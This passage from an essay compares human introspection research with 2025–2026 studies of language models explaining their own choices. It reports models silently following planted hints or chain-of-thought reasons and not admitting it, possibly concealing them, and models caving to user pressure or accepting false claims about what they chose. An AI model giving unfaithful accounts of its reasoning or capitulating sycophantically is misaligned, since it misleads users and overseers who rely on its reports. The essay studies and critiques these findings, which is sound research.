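In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of their initial responses. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning, the models said in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed hints.

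Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The 20.7% covers all responses to questions with hints, including those that a hint didn't change, so it is not an acknowledgement rate. In one example, a question about the meaning of GDP had a tag marking a wrong answer as verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer without mentioning the tag. If the tag had no effect, leaving it out did not make the explanation unfaithful.

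The 99.4% is also weak evidence that the models noticed the hints when they first answered. The follow-up question suggests there may have been a hint, and a model can look back at the original prompt. Mehta did not ask the same question after prompts without hints, so it is unclear how often the models would have said yes anyway. The students could not look back at their list, so their recall of the pairs is better evidence that they had retained the cues.

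Noticing a hint is different from knowing that it changed the answer, and Mehta's figures on this point are hard to interpret. Models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 cases. Mehta classifies 65 of these as admitted in response to the follow-up question and 317 as denied. But the models failed to confirm noticing a hint only about 33 times in the relevant trials, so most of the 317 can't be denials of noticing.

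They may instead be cases in which the model reported noticing the hint but denied being influenced by it. If so, models acknowledged the influence in 17% of the cases where they had silently followed a hint. About a third of the students said that the word pairs had probably affected them, but the two percentages are only loosely comparable because the students' figure includes those whose answers the pairs had not changed. The pattern would still be similar, with most people and most models aware of the cue but denying its effect.

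Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models open questions that called for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They chose topics for which the models almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein. They then inserted into the model's chain of thought a reason to leave that item out, as if the model had written it. The reasons ranged from fairly plausible ones, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, to extreme ones, such as hatred of humans.

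The inserted text usually worked. Without it, the models included the expected item over 99% of the time, and with it between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the type of reason. Hao and colleagues then asked why the item was missing and counted how many replies gave the inserted reason as the model's own:

| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
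| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The other replies often gave a new reason, for instance that the list was meant to cover diverse fields. These replies are more like the open-ended explanations of the students who said they liked the Tide box. They are not necessarily denials, since Hao and colleagues did not ask whether the inserted text had affected the list.

Some of the rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up replies, the same as the number of lists made with inserted reasons, so they seem to have asked why the item was missing even when it was on the list. DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item in 44% of its lists when the reason was plausible. If those lists are in the total, its rate among lists that left the item out could be as high as 63%. The correction makes little difference for the extreme reasons, where the rate could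 be at most about 20%.

The models may have recognized the extreme reasons as causes but avoided repeating them, because developers train models not to express hatred. In its private reasoning for one reply that did give the inserted reason, the model described it as a "highly unprofessional" instruction. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may likewise have denied a position effect because they didn't want to look silly.

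Hao and colleagues favour concealment as the explanation. They found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during its explanations partly matched patterns they associate with flattery and dishonesty. The match was strongest for flattery, with a correlation of at most 0.56. But a similar pattern could appear whenever a model politely answers a challenge to its work, so the match is weak evidence that the model was hiding something it knew.

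Where the reason appeared also mattered. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put an extreme reason for leaving out Abraham Lincoln in three places. When it was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 said it had left Lincoln out because the user had told it to. When the same text was in its chain of thought or in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, the model said it had chosen presidents by historical criteria. The low rates for reasons planted in the chain of thought therefore may not apply to hints in a user's question.

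### False claims of influence

An explanation can also be wrong because it cites a cue that had no effect. Maier's decoy led people to make this mistake, and Nisbett and Wilson found it in several of their studies. In one, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating.

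In another study, students read an extract from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased that impact.

The questions may have encouraged some of these claims. The experimenter apologised for the noise before asking about it, which implied that it might have mattered, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that such expectations could have affected the results. The noise might also have lowered some students' ratings and raised others' without changing the average, in which case some of the 55% would have been right.

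Mehta has the nearest figure for models. In a separate condition, Mehta instructed models to check each question for hints and state what they found. On questions that contained no hint, 68.2% of responses still counted as reporting one. This may be an overestimate, because Mehta detected reports automatically by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice". If the same search produced this figure, a response such as "I notice no hints" could have counted as a false report. The result also doesn't match the human errors very closely, because it concerns whether a hint was present, not whether it had an effect.

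The instruction to look for hints also changed the models' answers. In another of Mehta's experiments, it raised the share of responses that followed a wrong hint from 29.5% to 53.2% and lowered the share of correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7%. A model's report of a cue under this instruction may therefore reveal little about how it would have answered without the instruction. The same could be true of people coached to watch for influences while making a choice.

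A closer match to Maier's experiment would give a model two hints, one that reliably changes its answers and one that made no difference in earlier tests. The hint tests described here use one hint at a time, so a model that credits any hint in the prompt would get a high acknowledgement rate. Using two hints would show whether the model credits the one that changed its answer or just the one that sounds more convincing.

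## Anchoring and other biases

An anchor is a number or example that someone sees before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. A hint either changes an answer or doesn't, but an anchor's effect can vary in size, so people can be wrong about how large the effect was as well as about whether there was one.

Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, had students climb a flight of 23 stairs and then estimate how many they had climbed. The experimenter first asked some of them whether it was more or less than 35, and others whether it was more or less than 11. Estimates averaged 28.0 after the high anchor, 19.9 after the low one and 23.2 with no anchor. An anchoring index expresses the pull as a share of the distance between the two anchors:

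anchoring index = (28.0 − 19.9) ÷ (35 − 11) ≈ 0.34

An anchoring index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that human experiments usually give 0.4 to 0.6. The index varies by question. Results in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) give about 0.41 for estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations and 0.74 for estimates of the height of the tallest redwood.

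### What people say about anchors

Nisbett and Wilson describe an unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky, in which 60 psychology students guessed how University of Michigan students had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some first learned how one "randomly chosen" participant had behaved, which served as the anchor. The anchor's effect on their guesses ranged from huge to none at all, but right after guessing, they reported the same moderate reliance on it at both extremes.

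We would expect this if the students were using a causal theory. One person's behaviour is some evidence about the average, so a student with no memory of how they made the estimate could still sensibly answer "moderately". But the study was small, and Nisbett and Wilson measured anchoring by how closely the estimates clustered around the anchor. This measure would miss a student who used the anchor but thought the participant was unusual and so moved their estimate away from it.

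In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996), students copied an uninformative ID number of about 1,930 from a sticky note and checked some feature of it, such as whether it was greater than 100. They then estimated how many doctors the local phone book listed and rated how much writing down the number had affected their answer. On a nine-point scale, 79% chose the midpoint, which meant no effect. Yet these students' estimates averaged 322, compared with 221 for students who had received no number.

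As with the stockings, some of the denials were wrong, but the averages do not show how many. If the number had raised a few students' estimates all the way from 221 to 1,930, 6% of those who denied an effect would account for the whole difference. If it had raised everyone's estimate a little, nearly all the denials would be false. Some students only had to check the colour of the ink or count the digits, which had little effect on their estimates, and many of these students may have been right to deny an effect.

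People don't always deny the effect. In a later study by Wilson and colleagues, every student who received a number had to compare it with the number of doctors, which makes anchoring stronger. Only 5 of these 22 students said that the number they received had no effect. The students may have been unusually alert to a possible effect, since they were taking a social psychology class and Wilson and colleagues had offered a prize for accuracy.

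### Warnings about anchors

Wilson and colleagues also warned some students, correctly, that a large number in their heads would raise their estimates, and asked them not to let this happen. Students who heard this before comparing their ID number with the number of doctors gave average estimates of 487 to 539, depending on the wording and timing. Students who had received no number averaged 219. Another group, told wrongly that a large number would lower their estimates, averaged 641. The students therefore seem to have corrected for the anchor, but not by enough.

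Wilson and colleagues explain that knowing the direction of a bias is not enough to remove it, because a student would also need to know what they would have guessed without the number. This weakens Nisbett and Wilson's argument, made about the stockings, that position effects would disappear if people knew about them. A bias can persist in someone who knows about it, so its persistence is not evidence that they are unaware of it.

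The warning students received changed how much they thought the anchor had affected other people, with the highest ratings when the warning came late. Whichever warning they received, they rated the anchor's effect on themselves as close to "no effect".

### Eleven biases and what a correlation shows

The best evidence that people have some awareness of their biases comes from *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025). In two studies, 727 people did tasks that each induced one of 11 classic biases, including anchoring and the halo effect, in which liking someone affects judgments of their other qualities. Participants then said whether and how they thought each bias had influenced them. Across tasks, their reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate.

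A correlation of 0 would mean that people's reports were unrelated to how much a bias actually influenced them, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the reports rose exactly in line with the influence. If reports and influence both follow a bell curve and two people report different amounts of influence, the one who reports more was in fact influenced more in about 60% of such pairs at a correlation of 0.3, and in about 65% at 0.45. Guessing would be right half the time, so one person's report does provide evidence of how much the bias influenced them, but only weak evidence.

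Even a high correlation between reported and true influence would not show that people get the size of the influence right. If everyone reported exactly a tenth of the true influence, the correlation would be perfect. People may therefore have some sense of when a bias is stronger but still badly underestimate it.

A correlation also doesn't show how people arrived at their reports. In four of their studies, Wilson and colleagues found correlations of 0.21 to 0.31 between students' estimates and how much the students thought the anchor had influenced them. They did not treat this as proof of awareness, because a student who had given a high estimate might infer that the high anchor had raised it. Participants in the 11-bias study could have made similar inferences, or known from general experience which biases tend to be strong. Comparing their reports with observers' judgments would help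 test this, but Morris and colleagues do not mention such a comparison in their abstract.

However, the correlations may understate people's awareness. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers cannot establish whether a bias affected any single human decision. Any measure of one person's bias therefore contains error. If random error made up half the variation in measured influence, even perfectly accurate reports would correlate with measured influence at only about 0.7.

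The differences between individuals are also hard to interpret, because with so few tasks per person, some people will look very accurate by luck. If everyone's true correlation were 0.4, about 3% would still score above 0.8 over 11 tasks. Morris and colleagues say that "many" participants were nearly perfect, which suggests that some of the differences are real. Their conference abstract does not give results for each bias, so it is unclear whether people were as accurate about anchoring as about the others. People seem to be more accurate when they report how much each feature of the options counted in a series of choices (attribute weights).

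### The bias blind spot

The students Wilson and colleagues tested usually thought the anchor had influenced other people more than themselves. Psychologists call this tendency to see more bias in others the bias blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports strong evidence of it from two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases. In one experiment, 653 people read descriptions of biases and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average respondent showed each one. Their mean rating was 4.20 for themselves and 4.73 for the average respondent.

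Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations:

- People who think they are less biased than others may be right.
- People may look inward for signs of their own bias and find none, but judge other people by their behaviour.
- The effect may come from the wording of the task. The descriptions say that people in general show the bias, so participants have been told that the average respondent is biased but not that they are.

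Mandel and colleagues found the most support for the explanation based on wording. As that explanation predicts, ratings of the average respondent varied less than self-ratings, and 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, while 50% rated themselves above it.

This support is weaker than it looks. Self-ratings should vary more anyway, because they describe hundreds of different people, while the other ratings all describe the same average respondent. And if people rate others as more biased, for whatever reason, more of those ratings will fall above the midpoint. Wording also can't explain the whole effect, because Wilson and colleagues found a small blind spot among students they had told nothing about anchoring.

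The bias blind spot is a problem for a simple version of Nisbett and Wilson's account. If people explained their own judgments with the same causal theories they apply to everyone else, they should think they are as biased as other people. They seem to make an exception for themselves, perhaps because they did not feel the anchor's influence. That would mean they do consult their private experience, but it misleads them.

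Language models may show a similar bias. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with their predictions about a generic AI agent. It reports that, on six tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower on average. Their predictions about the generic agent matched their actual behaviour at least as well as their predictions about themselves did. The cause may differ from the one in people, since developers train models to behave well and a model may have learned to describe itself accordingly.

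### Anchoring in language models

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 questions. Some questions followed the same two steps as the stairs experiment, and others came after an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. They asked each question up to 100 times per condition and found clear anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. The two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest rates, and irrelevant numbers affected them on only 5% and 15% of questions.

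Anchors can affect a model much less when it already knows the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B had an anchoring index of zero for facts it knew and close to 1 for invented quantities. Similarly, when Wilson and colleagues asked students how many countries were in the United Nations, a random number swayed only those who knew little about the subject. But relying on an anchor is not obviously a mistake when a quantity is invented and the anchor is the only information available.

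In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. This lowered the average score that seven of the eight models gave, with the largest drop, 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one text that the researchers examined more closely, GPT-4.1 responded almost identically whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have been reacting to the claim that an earlier version had failed rather than anchoring on the number.

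Warnings had mixed results. On one summary, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores barely changed their total effect, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking it to reason step by step increased the effect to 0.63. But when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into categories, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and a warning removed that loss.

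Anchoring may not be typical of biases in models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on six biases and found that only anchoring moved their answers in the same direction as people's. For four of the others, including framing and loss aversion, all seven models leaned the opposite way, although the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. A model that explained these choices with the reasons people usually give could therefore get even the direction of the influence wrong.

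### Do models admit that an anchor swayed them?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have anchored a model's estimates and then counted how often its explanations mentioned the anchor's influence. Kapetanovic and colleagues came close, because their judges had to give a rationale with each score. They analysed the scores but did not report how often the rationales mentioned the earlier score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) examines whether a label in the prompt changes a judge's explanation when the verdict stays the same. This can show that the label influenced the explanation, but not whether the explanation mentions that influence.

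Huang and colleagues counted how often DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor. Mentions tended to be less common on questions where the anchor had little effect, so a mention may be a rough sign of influence. As with hints, though, the reasoning can mention the anchor without acknowledging that it affected the answer. On the two-step questions, the model also had to compare the anchor with the right answer, so it had a reason to mention the number whether or not it relied on it later.

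Making a model mention an anchor may weaken the anchor's effect. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, and anchoring fell on all five questions tested, whereas longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it. With so few questions, the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If it holds up, a high rate of mentions could mean that models are relying on the anchor when they bring it up unprompted, but that they rely on it less when they were told to restate it.

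## Defending choices that were secretly swapped

Studies of position effects, word pairs and anchors mostly rely on averages, which show that some people's explanations were wrong but not whose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Because the researchers knew which photograph each person had picked, they could check individual explanations against the real choice. They called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

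### The face experiment

Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the procedure went like this:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, each with a card showing the other face hidden behind it.
2. The participant pointed to the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, using his sleeve to cover the photograph the participant had chosen.
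4. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had turned down, and explained why they had chosen it.

The card was out of sight for only about two seconds. Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Some had only two or five seconds to choose, but even those who had unlimited time and saw the less similar pairs noticed no more than 27%. Interviews afterwards raised the overall rate to at most 26%.

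Inattention to the pictures probably doesn't explain the missed swaps. In an earlier computer version of the experiment, the researchers tracked people's eyes and found that they looked at the faces while choosing and while explaining their choices, but still missed 63% of the swaps.

However, the participants had no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. The 13% figure therefore reflects how closely unsuspecting people monitor a minor choice. They might have remembered much more about it if they had tried.

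Some of the explanations were certainly false, because they cited a feature that only the face on the card had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations must have been about the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman on the card looked solemn. Many fitted either face. A participant who says "nice eyes" after a swap is wrong about which woman they chose, but may be right that they were choosing by the eyes.

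### Explanations of real and swapped choices

Johansson and colleagues expected people to explain swapped choices very differently from real ones, for example with more hesitation or less detail. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped choices found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the two kinds of explanation were.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) searched more thoroughly in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They ran the experiment with 80 new participants and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations given after swaps that people had missed. They made about 50 comparisons, covering features such as hedges ("I suppose"), pauses, laughter, pronouns, nouns and adjectives.

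Only two differences were statistically significant, both when the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7% respectively. With 50 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce two or three significant differences. The same methods found more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so they could detect differences in this kind of material.

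The results could mean that people make up their reasons for real choices too, which the 2005 article mentions as a "radical" reading. The similarity in style is only weak support for this, because a true explanation and a false one can use the same words with the same confidence. Even deliberate lies are hard to detect from style, since software that relies on similar measures is right only about 60–65% of the time.

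### Jam, tea and moral opinions

In a commentary on the 2006 comparison, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that hardly anyone cares which of two strangers is more attractive. They suggested that people would be harder to fool about moral issues.

Johansson and colleagues replied with results from a supermarket, where they had asked shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and pick a favourite. They then secretly switched the contents of the jars and asked the shoppers to try their favourite again and explain the choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when the options were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

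In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers. People missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just given.

The other 31% caught both reversals. People caught fewer than half of the reversals overall, so if the catches had been independent, fewer than 25% of people would have caught both. Some people may have paid more attention than others, or catching one reversal may have made people suspect another. Johansson and colleagues thought catching a swap could also make people suspicious in the face experiment, so they also calculated detection rates that excluded any swaps after a person's first catch.

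People caught a larger share of the moral reversals than of the swapped faces, so Moore and Haggard were probably right that importance or familiarity makes people somewhat more likely to notice a swap. The survey tested whether people recognise their own moral opinions, but not whether the principles they cite produced those opinions.

### Annotators and swapped chatbot responses

Developers train chatbots partly on the judgments of annotators, who read two responses to the same message and say which is better. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to do this and gave each 20 pairs. For four pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice.

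The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 annotators missed all four of their swaps. One had picked a reasonable answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, this annotator praised the "specific and accurate information" in a response that described Lucifer as a planet.

However, most of the explanations were not like that one. Wu used language models to sort them by content, with some later corrections:

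| What the annotator wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Referred to content from the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Referred to content from the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Only 21% of the explanations clearly defended the swapped-in response. In 34.5%, the annotator seems to have been explaining the choice they originally made. Wu interprets this to mean that people remembered their choice but couldn't identify the swap. A simpler possibility is that they never reread the text. A participant can hardly avoid seeing the face on a card, but an annotator can type a reason from memory without looking at the response on the screen. That annotator would miss the swap and still describe the original choice honestly, so the 91% is a poor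 measure of how often people invent reasons.

Many of the choices may also have been close to arbitrary. The annotators agreed with the existing preference labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Noticing a swap and staying silent

Moore and Haggard also suggested that some participants might suspect a swap but not want to tell the experimenter. A person who knowingly goes along with a mistake out of politeness isn't confabulating, because confabulation is sincere.

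There is some evidence that people notice swaps without saying so at the time. In the face experiment, as many as half of the detections were reported only in the interview. Of Wu's 50 annotators, 11 objected to at least one swap and another nine never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 showed some awareness. Wu also cites a 2025 study of pupil size which suggests that people detect some swaps without reporting them. But questions asked afterwards can lead people to realise something they had missed, so a late report does not prove that the person noticed at the time.

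Johansson and colleagues doubt that many people notice the swap and stay silent. They described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to participants who had shown no suspicion, and 84% said they would notice such a swap. This evidence is limited, because someone who had noticed could truthfully give the same answer. It is more persuasive that, after testing nearly 500 people, the researchers reported that many were utterly surprised to learn about the swaps.

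Swaps can also change what people like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people have shown a stronger preference for the swapped-in option just after defending it. Wu cites an experiment in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Someone who was only humouring the experimenter would have little reason to change their preferences. People probably noticed some of the apparently missed swaps and kept quiet, but they are unlikely to have noticed most of them.

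### Telling models they chose the other response

Wu also tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model picked a response and explained why. The user then told the model, in a friendly tone, that it had preferred the other response, and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

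In another version, the models at first named only the response they preferred, without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still corrected the user almost every time. Wu concludes that some models catch the error by comparing the user's claim with the reasons they have written, not by monitoring their own choices.

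But DeepSeek-R1's choice was still in the conversation, and it plainly contradicted the user's claim. The model may have accepted the claim out of deference, like a participant who notices a swap but stays silent. The acceptance rate does not distinguish deference from a failure to notice the contradiction.

Models gave in far more often under open pressure, where the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models with usable results.

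The models' 91.4% is close to the annotators' 91%, but the two figures measure different things. The annotators accepted a false record of their choice, whereas the models changed their answer under pressure even though they had correct information about their original choice. Wu did not put the annotators under similar pressure, so there is no comparable human figure.

### Memory and rereading

A language model can read the whole conversation so far when it replies, including its own earlier messages, so it only has to check the text to correct a false claim about its choice. Participants in the face experiment had no transcript because they had chosen by pointing. The card in their hand was false evidence of their choice, and they could catch the swap only by trusting their memory over the card.

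People may judge what they chose partly by what they did, not only by their memory of the chosen item. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action. In the card trick, the participant's action was correct and only the result was wrong, which may have made the swap harder to notice.

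A fairer comparison would give people and models the same kind of evidence. People who had a written note of their choice and reasons would presumably catch most swaps. To put a model in the participant's position, an experimenter would have to alter the transcript itself.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) secretly swapped a language model's answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a study that focused on Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question easy enough for it to get right every time. They then replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one and asked for a final answer. The model switched away from the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the transcript showed its real answer.

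| Who was tested | What was false | What they could check it against | How often they went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's annotators | The response on the screen | Their memory | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasons | The user's claim | Its earlier choice and reasons | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without reasons | The user's claim | Its earlier choice | 51.7% |
| Kumaran and colleagues' model | Its answer in the transcript | The two numbers | 25.5% |

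The original answer was no longer in the transcript, so the model in the last row could not remember it, but the model could work out again which number was even. A choice between two faces or two chatbot responses has no correct answer to work out, although a model with a strong preference might make the same choice again.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked a model about the latitudes of cities, then hid or displayed its first answer before asking for a final one. In most cases they passed on advice that supposedly came from another model. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

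This difference disappeared when they said that the visible answer came from a different model. So the model seems to have stuck with an answer because the conversation presented that answer as its own. Something similar may happen to people who grow to like a photograph after the experimenter presents it as their choice.

### Secret choices that never happened

In all these experiments, the person or model had made a real choice before the researchers misrepresented it. Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) tested what models report when they had made no earlier choice. The prompt gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen.

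Their answers were spread across the ten options. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word from the text so far, and any randomness enters only when the software picks a word according to those probabilities. Every run of the game contained exactly the same text up to "DONE", so the model was in the same state each time. If it later says "3" in one run and "7" in another, the difference arose when it answered the later question, not when it was supposed to be choosing.

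Shkolnikov accepts that a model may favour some options from the start, but favouring an option in general is different from secretly choosing it in a particular game. The model also gave different answers when asked repeatedly about the same game, as one would expect if it had never settled on an option.

By contrast, the models were almost always accurate when there was a choice to report. If the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. In a separate test, Shkolnikov asked for the number listed beside the chosen option, and both models were right in all 160 cases. Once the models had named an option at random and that answer was part of the conversation, their later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

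The models' explanations followed the same pattern. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, such as that the option was even-numbered, the models gave that reason. When an option had only emerged at random, they explained why they had chosen it. Both kinds of explanation are worded as reports of an earlier decision, although there was anything earlier to report only in the first case.

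A person who secretly picks a number can usually remember it without writing it down, so their later report is about a choice they really made, even if the report is wrong. These models had nowhere to keep a secret choice, because they added only "DONE" to the conversation. A model that wrote its choice in a chain of thought, and could still read it later, would presumably report it as reliably as a choice supplied in the prompt.

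## Reporting how much each factor counted

A person can be right about what influenced a choice without introspecting. Suppose a man says he chose his flat mainly because it was cheap, and price did matter most. His answer is equally accurate whether he was aware of weighing the price as he decided, assumed that price matters most to everyone, or had noticed over the years that he always buys the cheapest thing.

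Comparing the chooser with an observer tests whether the chooser knows more than these other sources provide. An observer given a description of the situation can apply the same causal theories as the chooser, and one who also sees the choices can draw the same conclusions from them. If the chooser is still more accurate than that observer, they must have other information, which could come from introspection.

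### The job applicant study

Nisbett and Bellows made this comparison in 1977, in the study of a job applicant that Nisbett and Wilson rely on. Women read a long file about another woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts:

- whether the file made clear that she was physically attractive
- whether it mentioned a superb academic record
- whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
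- whether it said she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant

Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Nisbett and Bellows found each fact's true average effect by comparing the ratings of readers who had received it with those of readers who had not. The observers, who saw no file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

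Nisbett and Wilson predicted that readers would be accurate about what affected their judgments of intelligence, because people share clear ideas about what should count as evidence of it. They expected poor accuracy on the other three judgments, because earlier research had shown that some of the facts affect such judgments in surprising ways. For example, people tend to rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet her.

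| Judgment | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects | Correlation between readers' and observers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The observers did just as well as the readers. Their answers about intelligence had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, and on the other judgments they were about as inaccurate as the readers. Readers and observers agreed closely even when both were wrong, which suggests that they were using the same causal theories. Their agreement about intelligence is weaker evidence of this, since any two accurate sets of answers must resemble each other.

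The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one compares only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact. Two unrelated lists of five numbers have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time. So the readers could have known something about what affected their liking for the applicant even though the correlations were near zero.

### Group averages and individual reports

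Smith and Miller's objection to group averages applies to this study, because Nisbett and Bellows compared the average report with the average effect. Suppose the spilled coffee lowered one reader's liking by 1 point and another's by 3, and they reported drops of 3 and 5. Both exaggerated, but the reader who was affected more also reported the larger drop. The averages, a true drop of 2 and a reported drop of 4, show only the exaggeration.

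The averages are still informative. If every reader had accurately described how each fact affected her, the average report would have matched the average effect, apart from chance. A clear mismatch therefore means that many reports were wrong, even if some readers knew that a fact had affected them more than it affected others.

*In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) describes how Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each reader's ratings with her own reports. They found small but statistically significant correlations. Readers who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Smith and Miller call this clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

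That conclusion seems too strong. As with anchors, people can infer an influence from their own answer, so a reader who had given a very high rating might conclude that the academic record must have helped. An observer who knew the rating could make the same inference. The original observers knew nothing about individual readers' ratings, so comparing readers with them can't show how much of the correlation came from such inferences.

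Smith and Miller, among others, also thought the task was unfair. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so she could not tell how adding or removing a fact would change her judgment. Even the researchers could find the effects only by comparing groups. MacCoun says that Nisbett and his colleague Lee Ross replied that ordinary life is like this too. A student meets a warm teacher or a cold one, not two teachers who differ only in warmth. They added that showing people several versions creates a new problem, because people can then work out their reasons by watching their own responses.

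A single judgment is the right test of how far to trust everyday explanations, but it is too hard a test of whether people can ever detect such influences. Repeated judgments with a well-informed observer are better for that.

Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Wilson's position cannot be proved wrong. Nisbett and Wilson attribute a correct report to a causal theory that happened to fit, so neither correct nor incorrect reports count against them. The comparison with observers largely answers this objection, because Nisbett and Wilson would have been wrong if the readers had consistently done better than the observers.

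However, participants' answers may match observers' for reasons other than a lack of access to their own cognitive processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that treating this similarity as evidence against access confounds the test. For instance, both groups may give the answer they think the experimenter expects. A participant who had noticed the real influence would then look like someone who had not.

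### Repeated judgments

Several psychologists tried to improve on the job applicant study by having each person make many judgments. MacCoun summarises their results, which conflict.

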